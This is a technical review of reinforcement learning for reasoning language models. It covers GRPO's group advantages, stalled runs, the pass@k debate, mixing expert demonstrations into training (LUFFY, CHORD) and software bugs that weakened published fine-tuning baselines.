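# Expert Demonstrations, Curated Data and Model-Written Critiques in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models

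## How reinforcement learning trains reasoning, and how a stalled run shows

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a late stage in training a language model. The model attempts questions that have known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the text that led to a correct answer. The method needs no worked solutions. Its main uses are mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

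Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successes, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. Researchers have tried two main ways around this. One is to mix in demonstrations, which are complete worked solutions from a person or a stronger model. The other is to have a model write a critique of the failed attempts, let the model being trained try again with the critique in view, and train it on the corrected attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a critique-based method named Critique-GRPO in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They object to demonstrations because these depend on curated data, which somebody has to select, check and filter first.

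### From imitation to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete attempt at a question a rollout.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of training with a single formula. Every method adjusts the log-probability of each token in some text, but the source of the text and the coefficient on each token vary. Pretraining uses a huge general corpus and a coefficient that is always 1. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the coefficient at 1 but replaces the corpus with curated pairs of prompts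 and good responses, so the model imitates whatever the curators chose. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several responses, and the coefficient is 1 for those with the right answer and 0 for the rest.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the coefficient can also be negative, and its size depends on how an attempt compares with other attempts. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to put its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the answer key, which gives the reference answer without any reasoning. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. They give no reward for format or length. For programming tasks, test cases replace the answer key.

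### GRPO and a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most of the experiments below. For each question the policy writes a group of n rollouts, and the checker gives them rewards R₁ to Rₙ. The advantage of rollout i is its reward measured against the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

Yan et al. and Zhang et al. both omit the division by the standard deviation, following an earlier variant called Dr.GRPO. The standard deviation is small for questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight and biases the update. Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average.

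If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The successful rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each of the seven failures has 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. (Dividing by the standard deviation would make these about 2.65 and −0.38.) The update raises the probability of every token in the success and lowers the probability of every token in the failures, with one-seventh the weight. If all eight rollouts fail, the average is 0, each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and there is no update for that question.

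| Successes in 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

The bottom row has the same effect as the top one: a question the policy always solves teaches it nothing either.

The same advantage applies to every token in a rollout. A solution with nine sound steps and one mistake is penalized equally on every token, because the reward doesn't indicate where the mistake was.

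GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. The usual practice is to make more than one update from a batch, so the policy drifts away from the copy that wrote the rollouts. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio

rₜ = π(yₜ | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π′(yₜ | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, yₜ the token, π the policy as it now stands and π′ the copy that wrote the text. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. The quantity to maximise, summed over tokens, is

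min( rₜAᵢ , clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, because the expression stops growing, and a token in a failed rollout stops contributing once it has become 20% less likely. Clipping has no effect on an all-wrong group, because Aᵢ is zero whatever the ratio.

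All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. If the policy solves a question with probability p, eight independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. This happens in 43% of groups at p = 10% and 92% at p = 1%, so at 1% most rollouts are wasted even though the policy can sometimes solve the question. Adding one correct demonstration to the group, or one correct refinement written after a critique, would make the rewards differ and give the policy something to learn from.

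### What the training consumes

Training a model to reason with reinforcement learning requires only questions, an answer key for each, a checker, and a base model that sometimes succeeds. Spending more on data cannot easily make up for a base model that never does. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, wanted to train on puzzles about graphs, but their models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of them in 16 attempts, so they had to switch to models of 7 and 8 billion. When the base model was strong, they needed almost no questions. Training repeatedly on eight maths problems raised the score of a small maths-specialised model (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.7 points.

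Training also reduces the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are and is calculated as −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69; a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes why entropy falls. The policy samples its most probable correct solutions most often, so they receive most of the reinforcement and become even more probable. If entropy collapses, the eight rollouts become near copies of each other. Groups then tend to be all right or all wrong, and either way they are useless for training. Yan and colleagues add a small entropy bonus to the training objective to slow this down.

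### Signs of a stall

Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with four rollouts per question and looked for three symptoms. They used three open models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has no special training in reasoning; Qwen3-8B, which has such training; and Qwen3-8B-Base.

The first sign of a stalled run is a flat validation curve. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached 45–46% accuracy on 500 held-out problems after about 120 updates, and continuing to 420 updates made almost no difference. Raising the number of training questions from 4,000 to 32,000 also made almost no difference, which is fairly good evidence that a shortage of questions was not what limited accuracy. Qwen3-8B levelled off at 65–67% after about 200 updates.

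They then gave each trained model four new attempts at each of the 4,000 training questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed all four on 29.07% of the questions, Qwen3-8B-Base on 17.18% and Qwen3-8B on 3.75%. The share of questions left unsolved by the same training recipe therefore varies widely between models, which matters to anyone considering buying demonstrations. Qwen3-8B isn't clear evidence that a model can do without them, since Zhang and colleagues attribute some of its reasoning habits to extensive earlier training on expert demonstrations.

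Four attempts are too few to show that the model can't solve a question, though. If it solves a question one time in ten, it will fail all four attempts 66% of the time, so it could have solved some of the 29% with more attempts. Sampling each failed question another 64 times would separate the questions it rarely solves from those it never solves, and would take little compute compared with the training run.

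The remaining symptom concerns self-reflection, where a model stops to check or revise its own work. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark which of six behaviours appeared in correct solutions to problems that the models had failed before training and solved afterwards. Planning, such as splitting a problem into subgoals, appeared most often. Backtracking, checking and similar behaviours were rare in the maths solutions of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and noticeable only in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that spontaneous self-correction does little to help a stalled model. This is the weakest of the three diagnostics because it counts behaviours in correct solutions without comparing them with incorrect ones, so it cannot show whether a common behaviour contributes to success.

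A validation curve can also flatten because the policy has mostly run out of hard training questions, which calls for a different remedy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. After the fifth pass, validation accuracy stayed at around 72% while success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%. Over the whole run, the share of questions that the policy solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Paying for demonstrations of questions it had already mastered would have wasted money.

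Rahman and colleagues show that training reward nearing its maximum early can also be a warning sign. They record the update at which reward first comes within 1% of its maximum. On eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates, while Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 and gained far less on held-out problems. The Llama model was reaching right answers through steps that did not support them, which amounts to memorising. When diagnosing a stall, it therefore helps to log the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups alongside accuracy. Demonstrations and critiques address stalls with a high share of all-wrong groups.

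### Does a stall mean the model needs outside help?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute over this. It uses pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For a question that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which questions the model can solve at all.

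Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They interpret this to mean that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose a few. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. If they are right, a stalled run has exhausted the solutions the base model could already produce, and any new ones have to come from outside the model.

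One reply is that pass@k gives full credit for lucky answers, since with hundreds of attempts a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and finds that RLVR then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. Their check leaves more room for luck on competition questions, where it covered only a handful.

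Another reply is that the training runs were too short. ProRL, an Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of updates and reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later Nvidia paper, found that the ProRL model levelled off after about 3,000 updates and then got worse.

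Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the crossing curves were statistically sound and found that many were not. Of nine public RLVR models tested at the usual token limits, only one showed both a gain with few attempts and a loss with many. That result was narrow and did not survive a correction for running many tests. The limit on answer length mattered a great deal, because attempts that were cut off counted as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 30.6% of its attempts, against 12.2% for its trained version. With the limit at 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two models of 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base, while two of 7 billion showed no statistically supported loss. One of the two that fell behind was ProRL's model, which led its base by 11.4 points at one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 at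 128.

Yang also trained models under controlled conditions. All four GRPO runs fell below the base model at around 200 attempts per question and stayed below it up to 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. GRPO improved results on most hard questions, but on 2–3% of the questions the base model could solve, the trained model collapsed to repeating a single wrong answer. For most of these, it still failed when given a long opening section of a correct solution. The base model had solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts; after training, the model solved one 105 times and the other 0 times.

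The averages therefore hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made some questions solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number of previously solvable questions were no longer solved, so the total fell. Failing 256 times does not prove that a question is out of reach, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts would still fail all 256 in 77% of cases. When they trained only on questions with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The all-wrong group in the worked example above gave no training signal because GRPO subtracts the group average. Chen and colleagues score failures −1 and do not subtract the average, so an all-wrong group still makes the wrong attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else.

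Results in programming suggest that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) also found that the trained model kept its lead up to pass@256 in competitive programming. It suggests that training has more to discover there because the range of possible solutions is wider and running the code provides feedback. Both starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning alone is enough.

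The largest recent comparison, Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), gives less reason for optimism. It compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were developed from, and split each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, reliability (being right more often once finished), and "reach" (success on questions that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse). Most of the change came from finishing when the token limit was tight, and from reliability when it was generous. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. If anything, this figure overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model that fails eight times may still be able to solve the question. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. Training enabled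 one small model to solve 29 school maths problems it had previously got wrong, but the untrained model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts.

On balance, standard RLVR can give a model new solutions, but in mathematics it mostly helps the model produce solutions it could already find more reliably. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the results may differ for much larger ones.

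In some cases, the model needs something that has to come from outside reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on artificial problems that call for forward or backward reasoning. Models that had seen only one strategy improved under reinforcement learning, then stopped improving at about 60% and 50%. A model that had seen both learned to choose between them and did much better. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama3.2-3B-Base with weak signals (few questions, or noisy rewards). The model learned to generalise only after supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, and fine-tuning on just the final solutions to the same questions failed.

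Outside help does not guarantee improvement either. In a small run, Shan Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, but could not show an improvement over plain reinforcement learning on new problems.

### Cheaper things to try first

The token limit is the easiest thing to check. If the rollouts in an all-wrong group hit the limit before finishing, the model may need a longer limit rather than new data.

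After the ProRL model had levelled off with 16 rollouts per question, Liu and colleagues continued training it with 512, and its maths scores began to rise again. Part of the explanation is that a larger group is less likely to contain only wrong answers. For a question that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, 16 rollouts all fail 85% of the time and 512 all fail less than 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues also use a simplified model of one update to argue that reinforcing sampled tokens can take probability away from correct tokens that were not sampled, and that this side effect shrinks as the sample grows. Using 512 rollouts means generating 32 times as much text per question, but they report that larger batches nearly doubled the speed of generation on their hardware and that the method gave better results for the same training time.

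Question selection saves computation and is now routine. Rahman and colleagues sample 16 attempts per question before training and keep only questions with between 1 and 15 successes. Liu and colleagues apply the same filter during training, dropping every group of attempts that is all right or all wrong, which removes the zero-advantage groups from each batch. The model doesn't train on the discarded questions, so a run may look healthy because they have been left out. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which questions the base model could solve and the trained model no longer can, which would reveal some of these hidden failures.

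Selecting which questions to train on can also preserve the range of questions a model can solve. Chen and colleagues left out of each update any question that the policy had solved in at least six of eight rollouts. On Minerva, pass@256 was 80.8%, compared with 77.9% when all questions were included and 80.9% for the base model, but pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 35.0%. Stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 gave a smaller gain in pass@256 and a smaller loss in pass@1, with a quarter of the computation.

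A curriculum orders training from easier to harder questions, in the hope that skills learned on the easier ones will lift the success rate on the harder ones above zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward cannot become informative on questions the model never solves without some added structure. A related method is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved, and training with plain GRPO did not help. The experimenters then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, which raised the success rate slightly above zero, and switched back to all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply and finished nearly 100 percentage points above where it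 had started. The method used no demonstrations, but it depends on having test cases that can be passed one at a time, and a maths question with a single number for an answer has none.

Sampling more rollouts also helps little when the policy almost never succeeds. If it solves a question once in ten thousand attempts, all 512 rollouts in a group will still be wrong 95% of the time. Unless easier questions or a graded reward can raise that rate, the first correct solution will have to come from something other than the policy's unaided attempts.

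## Mixing complete expert solutions into training

When a policy almost never solves a question, a stronger model can supply a solution. In most of the experiments below, this expert is DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Its solutions are off-policy, meaning that the current policy did not write them.

The standard recipe is to first fine-tune the policy on expert demonstrations for a few passes, which raises its success rate. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then trains the policy on its own rollouts.

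Mixed-policy methods combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage. The simplest add an imitation loss to the GRPO loss. GRPO scores the rollouts as usual, and the imitation loss raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, whether or not the policy can already solve the question. Others put the demonstration into the GRPO group as if the policy had written it, so its advantage determines its weight in the update. The best-known example is LUFFY (Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance), which Yan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025.

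### One demonstration in a group of eight

For each question, LUFFY takes seven rollouts from the policy and one DeepSeek-R1 solution. The solution has already passed an answer check, so its reward is always 1. All eight rewards go into the same average. If s of the seven rollouts succeed, the average is (s + 1)/8, and the demonstration's advantage is

1 − (s + 1)/8 = (7 − s)/8

| Policy's successes in 7 | Group average | Advantage of the demonstration | Advantage of a failed rollout |
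|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | none present |

Plain GRPO would have learned nothing from the group in the top row. Adding the demonstration pushes the policy strongly towards the expert's solution. When the policy succeeds in six of seven attempts, this push is a seventh as strong. The policy's own successes have the same advantage as the demonstration, so imitation fades separately for each question as the policy learns to solve it, without a preset schedule.

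For the demonstration, the denominator of GRPO's probability ratio is DeepSeek-R1's probability for the token. Yan and colleagues set this to 1 for every token, so the ratio reduces to π, the policy's own probability for the expert's token. R1's true probabilities would be awkward to obtain because R1 divides text into tokens differently from the models they train, and public collections of R1 solutions contain only the text. They also drop clipping for the demonstration, where it would have had no effect because the ratio cannot exceed 1 and the demonstration's advantage is never negative.

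Setting the probability to 1 has the side effect of giving less weight to expert tokens that are unlikely under the policy. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, while fine-tuning follows the gradient of log π alone. Putting a demonstration in the group is therefore equivalent to fine-tuning on it with each token weighted by π times the advantage. For the same advantage, an expert token with a 90% chance under the policy gets 90 times the weight of one with a 1% chance. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the unlikely tokens are the ones that carry abilities the policy lacks.

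In practice, training raised the probability of outputs the policy was already somewhat likely to produce. The policy's entropy collapsed much faster than under ordinary GRPO. Validation accuracy rose quickly, then flattened and ended level with the on-policy run.

### Policy shaping

To fix this, Yan and colleagues pass the ratio through a shaping function,

f(x) = x / (x + γ), with γ = 0.1

Its derivative is f′(x) = γ / (x + γ)². The ratio is π, so the gradient of f(π) is f′(π) times the gradient of π, or

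γπ / (π + γ)² × the gradient of log π

The fraction in front is the token's new weight, again before multiplying by the advantage.

| Policy's probability π for the expert's token | Unshaped weight π | Shaped weight γπ/(π + γ)² | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 8.3 times larger |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 times larger |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 times smaller |

Shaping strengthens the signal for tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and weakens it above that. The weight peaks where the token's probability π equals γ. Yan and colleagues tried five values of γ between 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.1 worked best, though they compared the values on the same benchmarks as their main result, which slightly favours the winner. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also chose 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

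Shaping gives only limited help to very improbable tokens. When π is very small, the shaped weight is close to π/γ, or 10π, so a token with a probability of one in ten thousand still gets a weight of only 0.001. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) raises this objection for teaching a model new facts, where the important tokens are ones the model would hardly ever produce.

Yan and colleagues also removed clipping from the policy's own rollouts, which had hit the clipping limit more often once demonstrations were mixed in. On six maths benchmarks, training on mixed groups without shaping averaged 44.4, below ordinary on-policy GRPO at 45.5. Shaping raised the average to 47.8, and removing clipping as well raised it to 50.1. Without demonstrations, both changes lowered on-policy GRPO's average, to 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without clipping.

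They also prove that the mixed objective converges to a point where the gradient is zero, though that point need not be a good policy. The proof assumes that the importance weights stay above some positive minimum, which is hard to satisfy for tokens that the policy gives very low probability.

### LUFFY's first results

For their main tests, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 questions, each with one checked R1 solution. The maths column below averages six benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench). The out-of-distribution column averages three tests of science and general knowledge (ARC-c, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro), which differ from the training questions.

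| Training method | Maths | Out-of-distribution | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| On-policy GRPO | 45.5 | 57.3 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| GRPO with an imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY, 500 updates | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, 860 updates | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

The paper's abstract reports that LUFFY gained 6.4 points in maths and 6.2 out of distribution over earlier public models, which other teams had trained on other data. The 500-update version of LUFFY beat Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run by 4.6 points in maths and 0.5 out of distribution, so the demonstrations helped with maths and made little difference elsewhere. LUFFY did beat the other methods that used demonstrations by a large margin out of distribution.

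Much of the saving in GPU time came from shorter answers, which take less time to generate during reinforcement learning. On the maths benchmarks, the LUFFY model's answers averaged 2,832 tokens and the fine-tuned model's 4,646. The LUFFY model still copied a good deal of R1's wording. On BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, its answers scored 44.8 against R1's, compared with 57.5 for the fine-tuned model and 8.8 for the on-policy one. LUFFY also doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations to buy, because it needs one for every training question, although it goes through the set fewer times.

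The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose Meta model that is weak at maths, bear most directly on all-wrong groups. Yan and colleagues made an easy set of 7,300 questions that R1 had solved within 2,000 tokens, and a hard set of 25,400 that it had solved within 4,000. On the hard set, the reward from on-policy training fell to zero and stayed there, while LUFFY's rose steadily.

LUFFY provided a training signal where on-policy GRPO had none, but the Llama model still did poorly on the math benchmarks. After training on the easy set, it averaged 13.2 with LUFFY, 9.6 with on-policy GRPO and 5.9 with fine-tuning. Meta's own instruction-tuned version, with none of this training, scored 17.1.

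*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) notes that a correct sample in every group probably inflates LUFFY's training reward. If a plot averages over all eight samples in the group, it will show a reward of 0.125 even when the policy solves nothing. Plotting the reward of the policy's own rollouts separately avoids this problem in LUFFY and similar methods.

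### CHORD and other weightings

In Yan and colleagues' table, the plain imitation loss had the worst maths results. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked into why in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* and proposed a method called CHORD. They worked with instruction-tuned models, which already have a settled style. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped, then rose above its starting level, then fell again. They interpreted this as the policy losing its established patterns, adapting to the expert's, and then overfitting to a limited set of examples.

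CHORD combines the two losses as

(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × imitation loss

where μ lies between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ is 1 for a while and then drops to 0. One version, CHORD-μ, lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates. When the experimenters held μ constant instead, at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02, the results were no better than pure reinforcement learning or clearly worse, which fits the poor showing of the imitation loss in Yan and colleagues' experiment. A constant μ keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's style while GRPO reinforces its own.

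The other version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each token's imitation loss by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability for the expert's token. This gives weights of 0.0099, 0.09 and 0.09 at probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9. Apart from the multipliers in front, CHORD-φ and LUFFY treat a token at 0.9 alike, but LUFFY gives a token at 0.01 about eight times more weight. Yan and colleagues regard very unlikely tokens as the most worth learning, whereas Zhang, Xie and colleagues regard them as the most likely to disrupt the policy. Zhang's group chose p(1 − p) because entropy shot up when they added demonstrations with no token weights and collapsed when they weighted each token by its probability. CHORD's imitation loss has no advantage term, so a demonstration does not count for less once the policy can solve the question.

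They tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure GRPO | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| Best fine-tuning, then GRPO | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

CHORD outperformed LUFFY in this comparison with 5,000 expert demonstrations to LUFFY's 20,000. The model's maths answers averaged about 6,100 tokens after training with CHORD-μ, as long as R1's, and about 2,400 after training with CHORD-φ.

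CHORD's lead over LUFFY did not carry over to a different starting model. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, reran both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where CHORD averaged 45.2 in maths and LUFFY 48.4. CHORD may have an advantage only when the model has an established style to preserve or when the set of demonstrations is small. Zhong and colleagues' method trains on the opening part of each expert solution, and they tried several imitation losses within it. Their loss gave 49.1, CHORD's 48.9 and LUFFY's 48.2. These close scores suggest that the exact shape of the weighting curve matters less than the debate about it implies.

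Other methods balance the two signals differently. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of the imitation loss in *SRFT* as 0.5 × e^(−H), where H is the policy's entropy. The weight is 0.47 at an entropy of 0.06 and 0.25 at 0.69, so the policy imitates less when it is more uncertain. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the questions that the policy keeps failing. HPT fine-tunes on a question's demonstration if the policy's average reward is at or below a threshold, and uses GRPO otherwise. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) groups LUFFY with S-GRPO, which also puts complete expert solutions among the rollouts.

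### Later runs of LUFFY

LUFFY became a common baseline in 2026. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with LUFFY and CHORD, *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) uses LUFFY for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026) uses it for models that reason about video.

Reruns of LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-7B have scored below the 50.1 that Yan and colleagues reported. Zhong and colleagues got 48.4. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, got 46.3 from a single run, though their out-of-distribution average of 58.0 matched the original. Both reruns still beat the original on-policy score of 45.5, but by a smaller margin than in the original result.

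Stability is a bigger worry. Zhong and colleagues saw LUFFY become unstable late in training under its standard settings. When they made four updates from each batch of rollouts instead of two, it collapsed halfway through training, with entropy exploding. They blame the missing clip, because without it a token's ratio can grow without limit, and each extra update makes this worse. If they are right, removing the clip, which added 2.3 points in Yan and colleagues' experiment, also makes the method fragile. LUFFY collapsed again when Zhong and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B.

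After training with LUFFY, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B scored 41.5 in maths and 60.7 on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.7 on ARC-c and 1.0 on GPQA-diamond. The last two are multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 25, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in a form the checker could read.

Other teams have had similar trouble. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), which covers several subjects besides maths, LUFFY and Critique-GRPO both collapsed mid-run and often did worse than on-policy training. The paper attributes this to how much the outside text differed from the policy's own. *RePO* (2026) attributes the instability to a mismatch between the expert's token vocabulary and the policy's, and reports that the instability is worst on hard examples. These explanations are compatible, and the papers do not establish how much each factor contributes.

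One later result favours LUFFY on the question of whether outside solutions extend what a model can solve. Zhong and colleagues gave several models up to 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The LUFFY model beat both the base model and the GRPO-trained model at every number of attempts, and at 256 it solved about 67% of the problems, compared with 60.5% for a fine-tuned model. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between LUFFY and fine-tuning is about two problems. LUFFY's lead over the base model at high numbers of attempts is stronger evidence, because models trained with ordinary RLVR often lose that lead as attempts increase.

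### The faulty fine-tuning baseline

The case for mixed-policy methods was that they outperformed fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that two software bugs had weakened the fine-tuning in the baseline LUFFY was compared against, and probably in the baselines for several of its successors.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A GPU often cannot process a whole batch at once, so the software splits the batch into slices, computes a gradient for each and adds them up. When users moved the optimizer to the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, it received only the first slice's gradient. With eight slices per batch, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect. Training didn't crash, and the model still learned, but less well.

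The other bug was that OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss within each slice and then averaged those averages. If one slice holds 1,000 solution tokens and another holds 9,000, each token in the short slice counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and measured the average score on a slightly different set of six benchmarks. The average was 48.3 with both bugs, 53.4 with the optimizer fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate training framework with neither bug gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the bugs caused the low scores. LUFFY was trained on that framework, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of competing methods.

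On the original six maths benchmarks, with the same model and the same demonstrations, the corrected results look very different:

| Training method | Maths | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, as Yan and colleagues reported it | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning then GRPO, as Yan and colleagues reported it | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning then GRPO, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
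| LUFFY, as Yan and colleagues reported it | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 58.0 |

Fine-tuning alone now beats LUFFY in maths, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO beats it by about 7 points, even using LUFFY's published scores. The best published mixed-policy score in maths is SRFT's 53.2. Fine-tuning alone damages performance outside maths, but the reinforcement-learning stage reverses this. SRFT still leads out of distribution, at 62.5.

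SRFT had a different problem with its baseline, which was fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate LUFFY used for fine-tuning. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced SRFT's settings, the fine-tuned model scored 5.5 points lower than with LUFFY's settings.

The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which LUFFY had seemed most useful. Over five maths benchmarks, fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 43.7, fine-tuning alone 33.9 and LUFFY 14.4. HPT, the best mixed-policy method, reached 21.5. After fine-tuning, the model started reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, so nearly every group provided a learning signal. Under LUFFY, its reward started near zero and barely improved in 500 updates. One demonstration among seven failures gives a model little to learn from when it still has most of the subject to learn.

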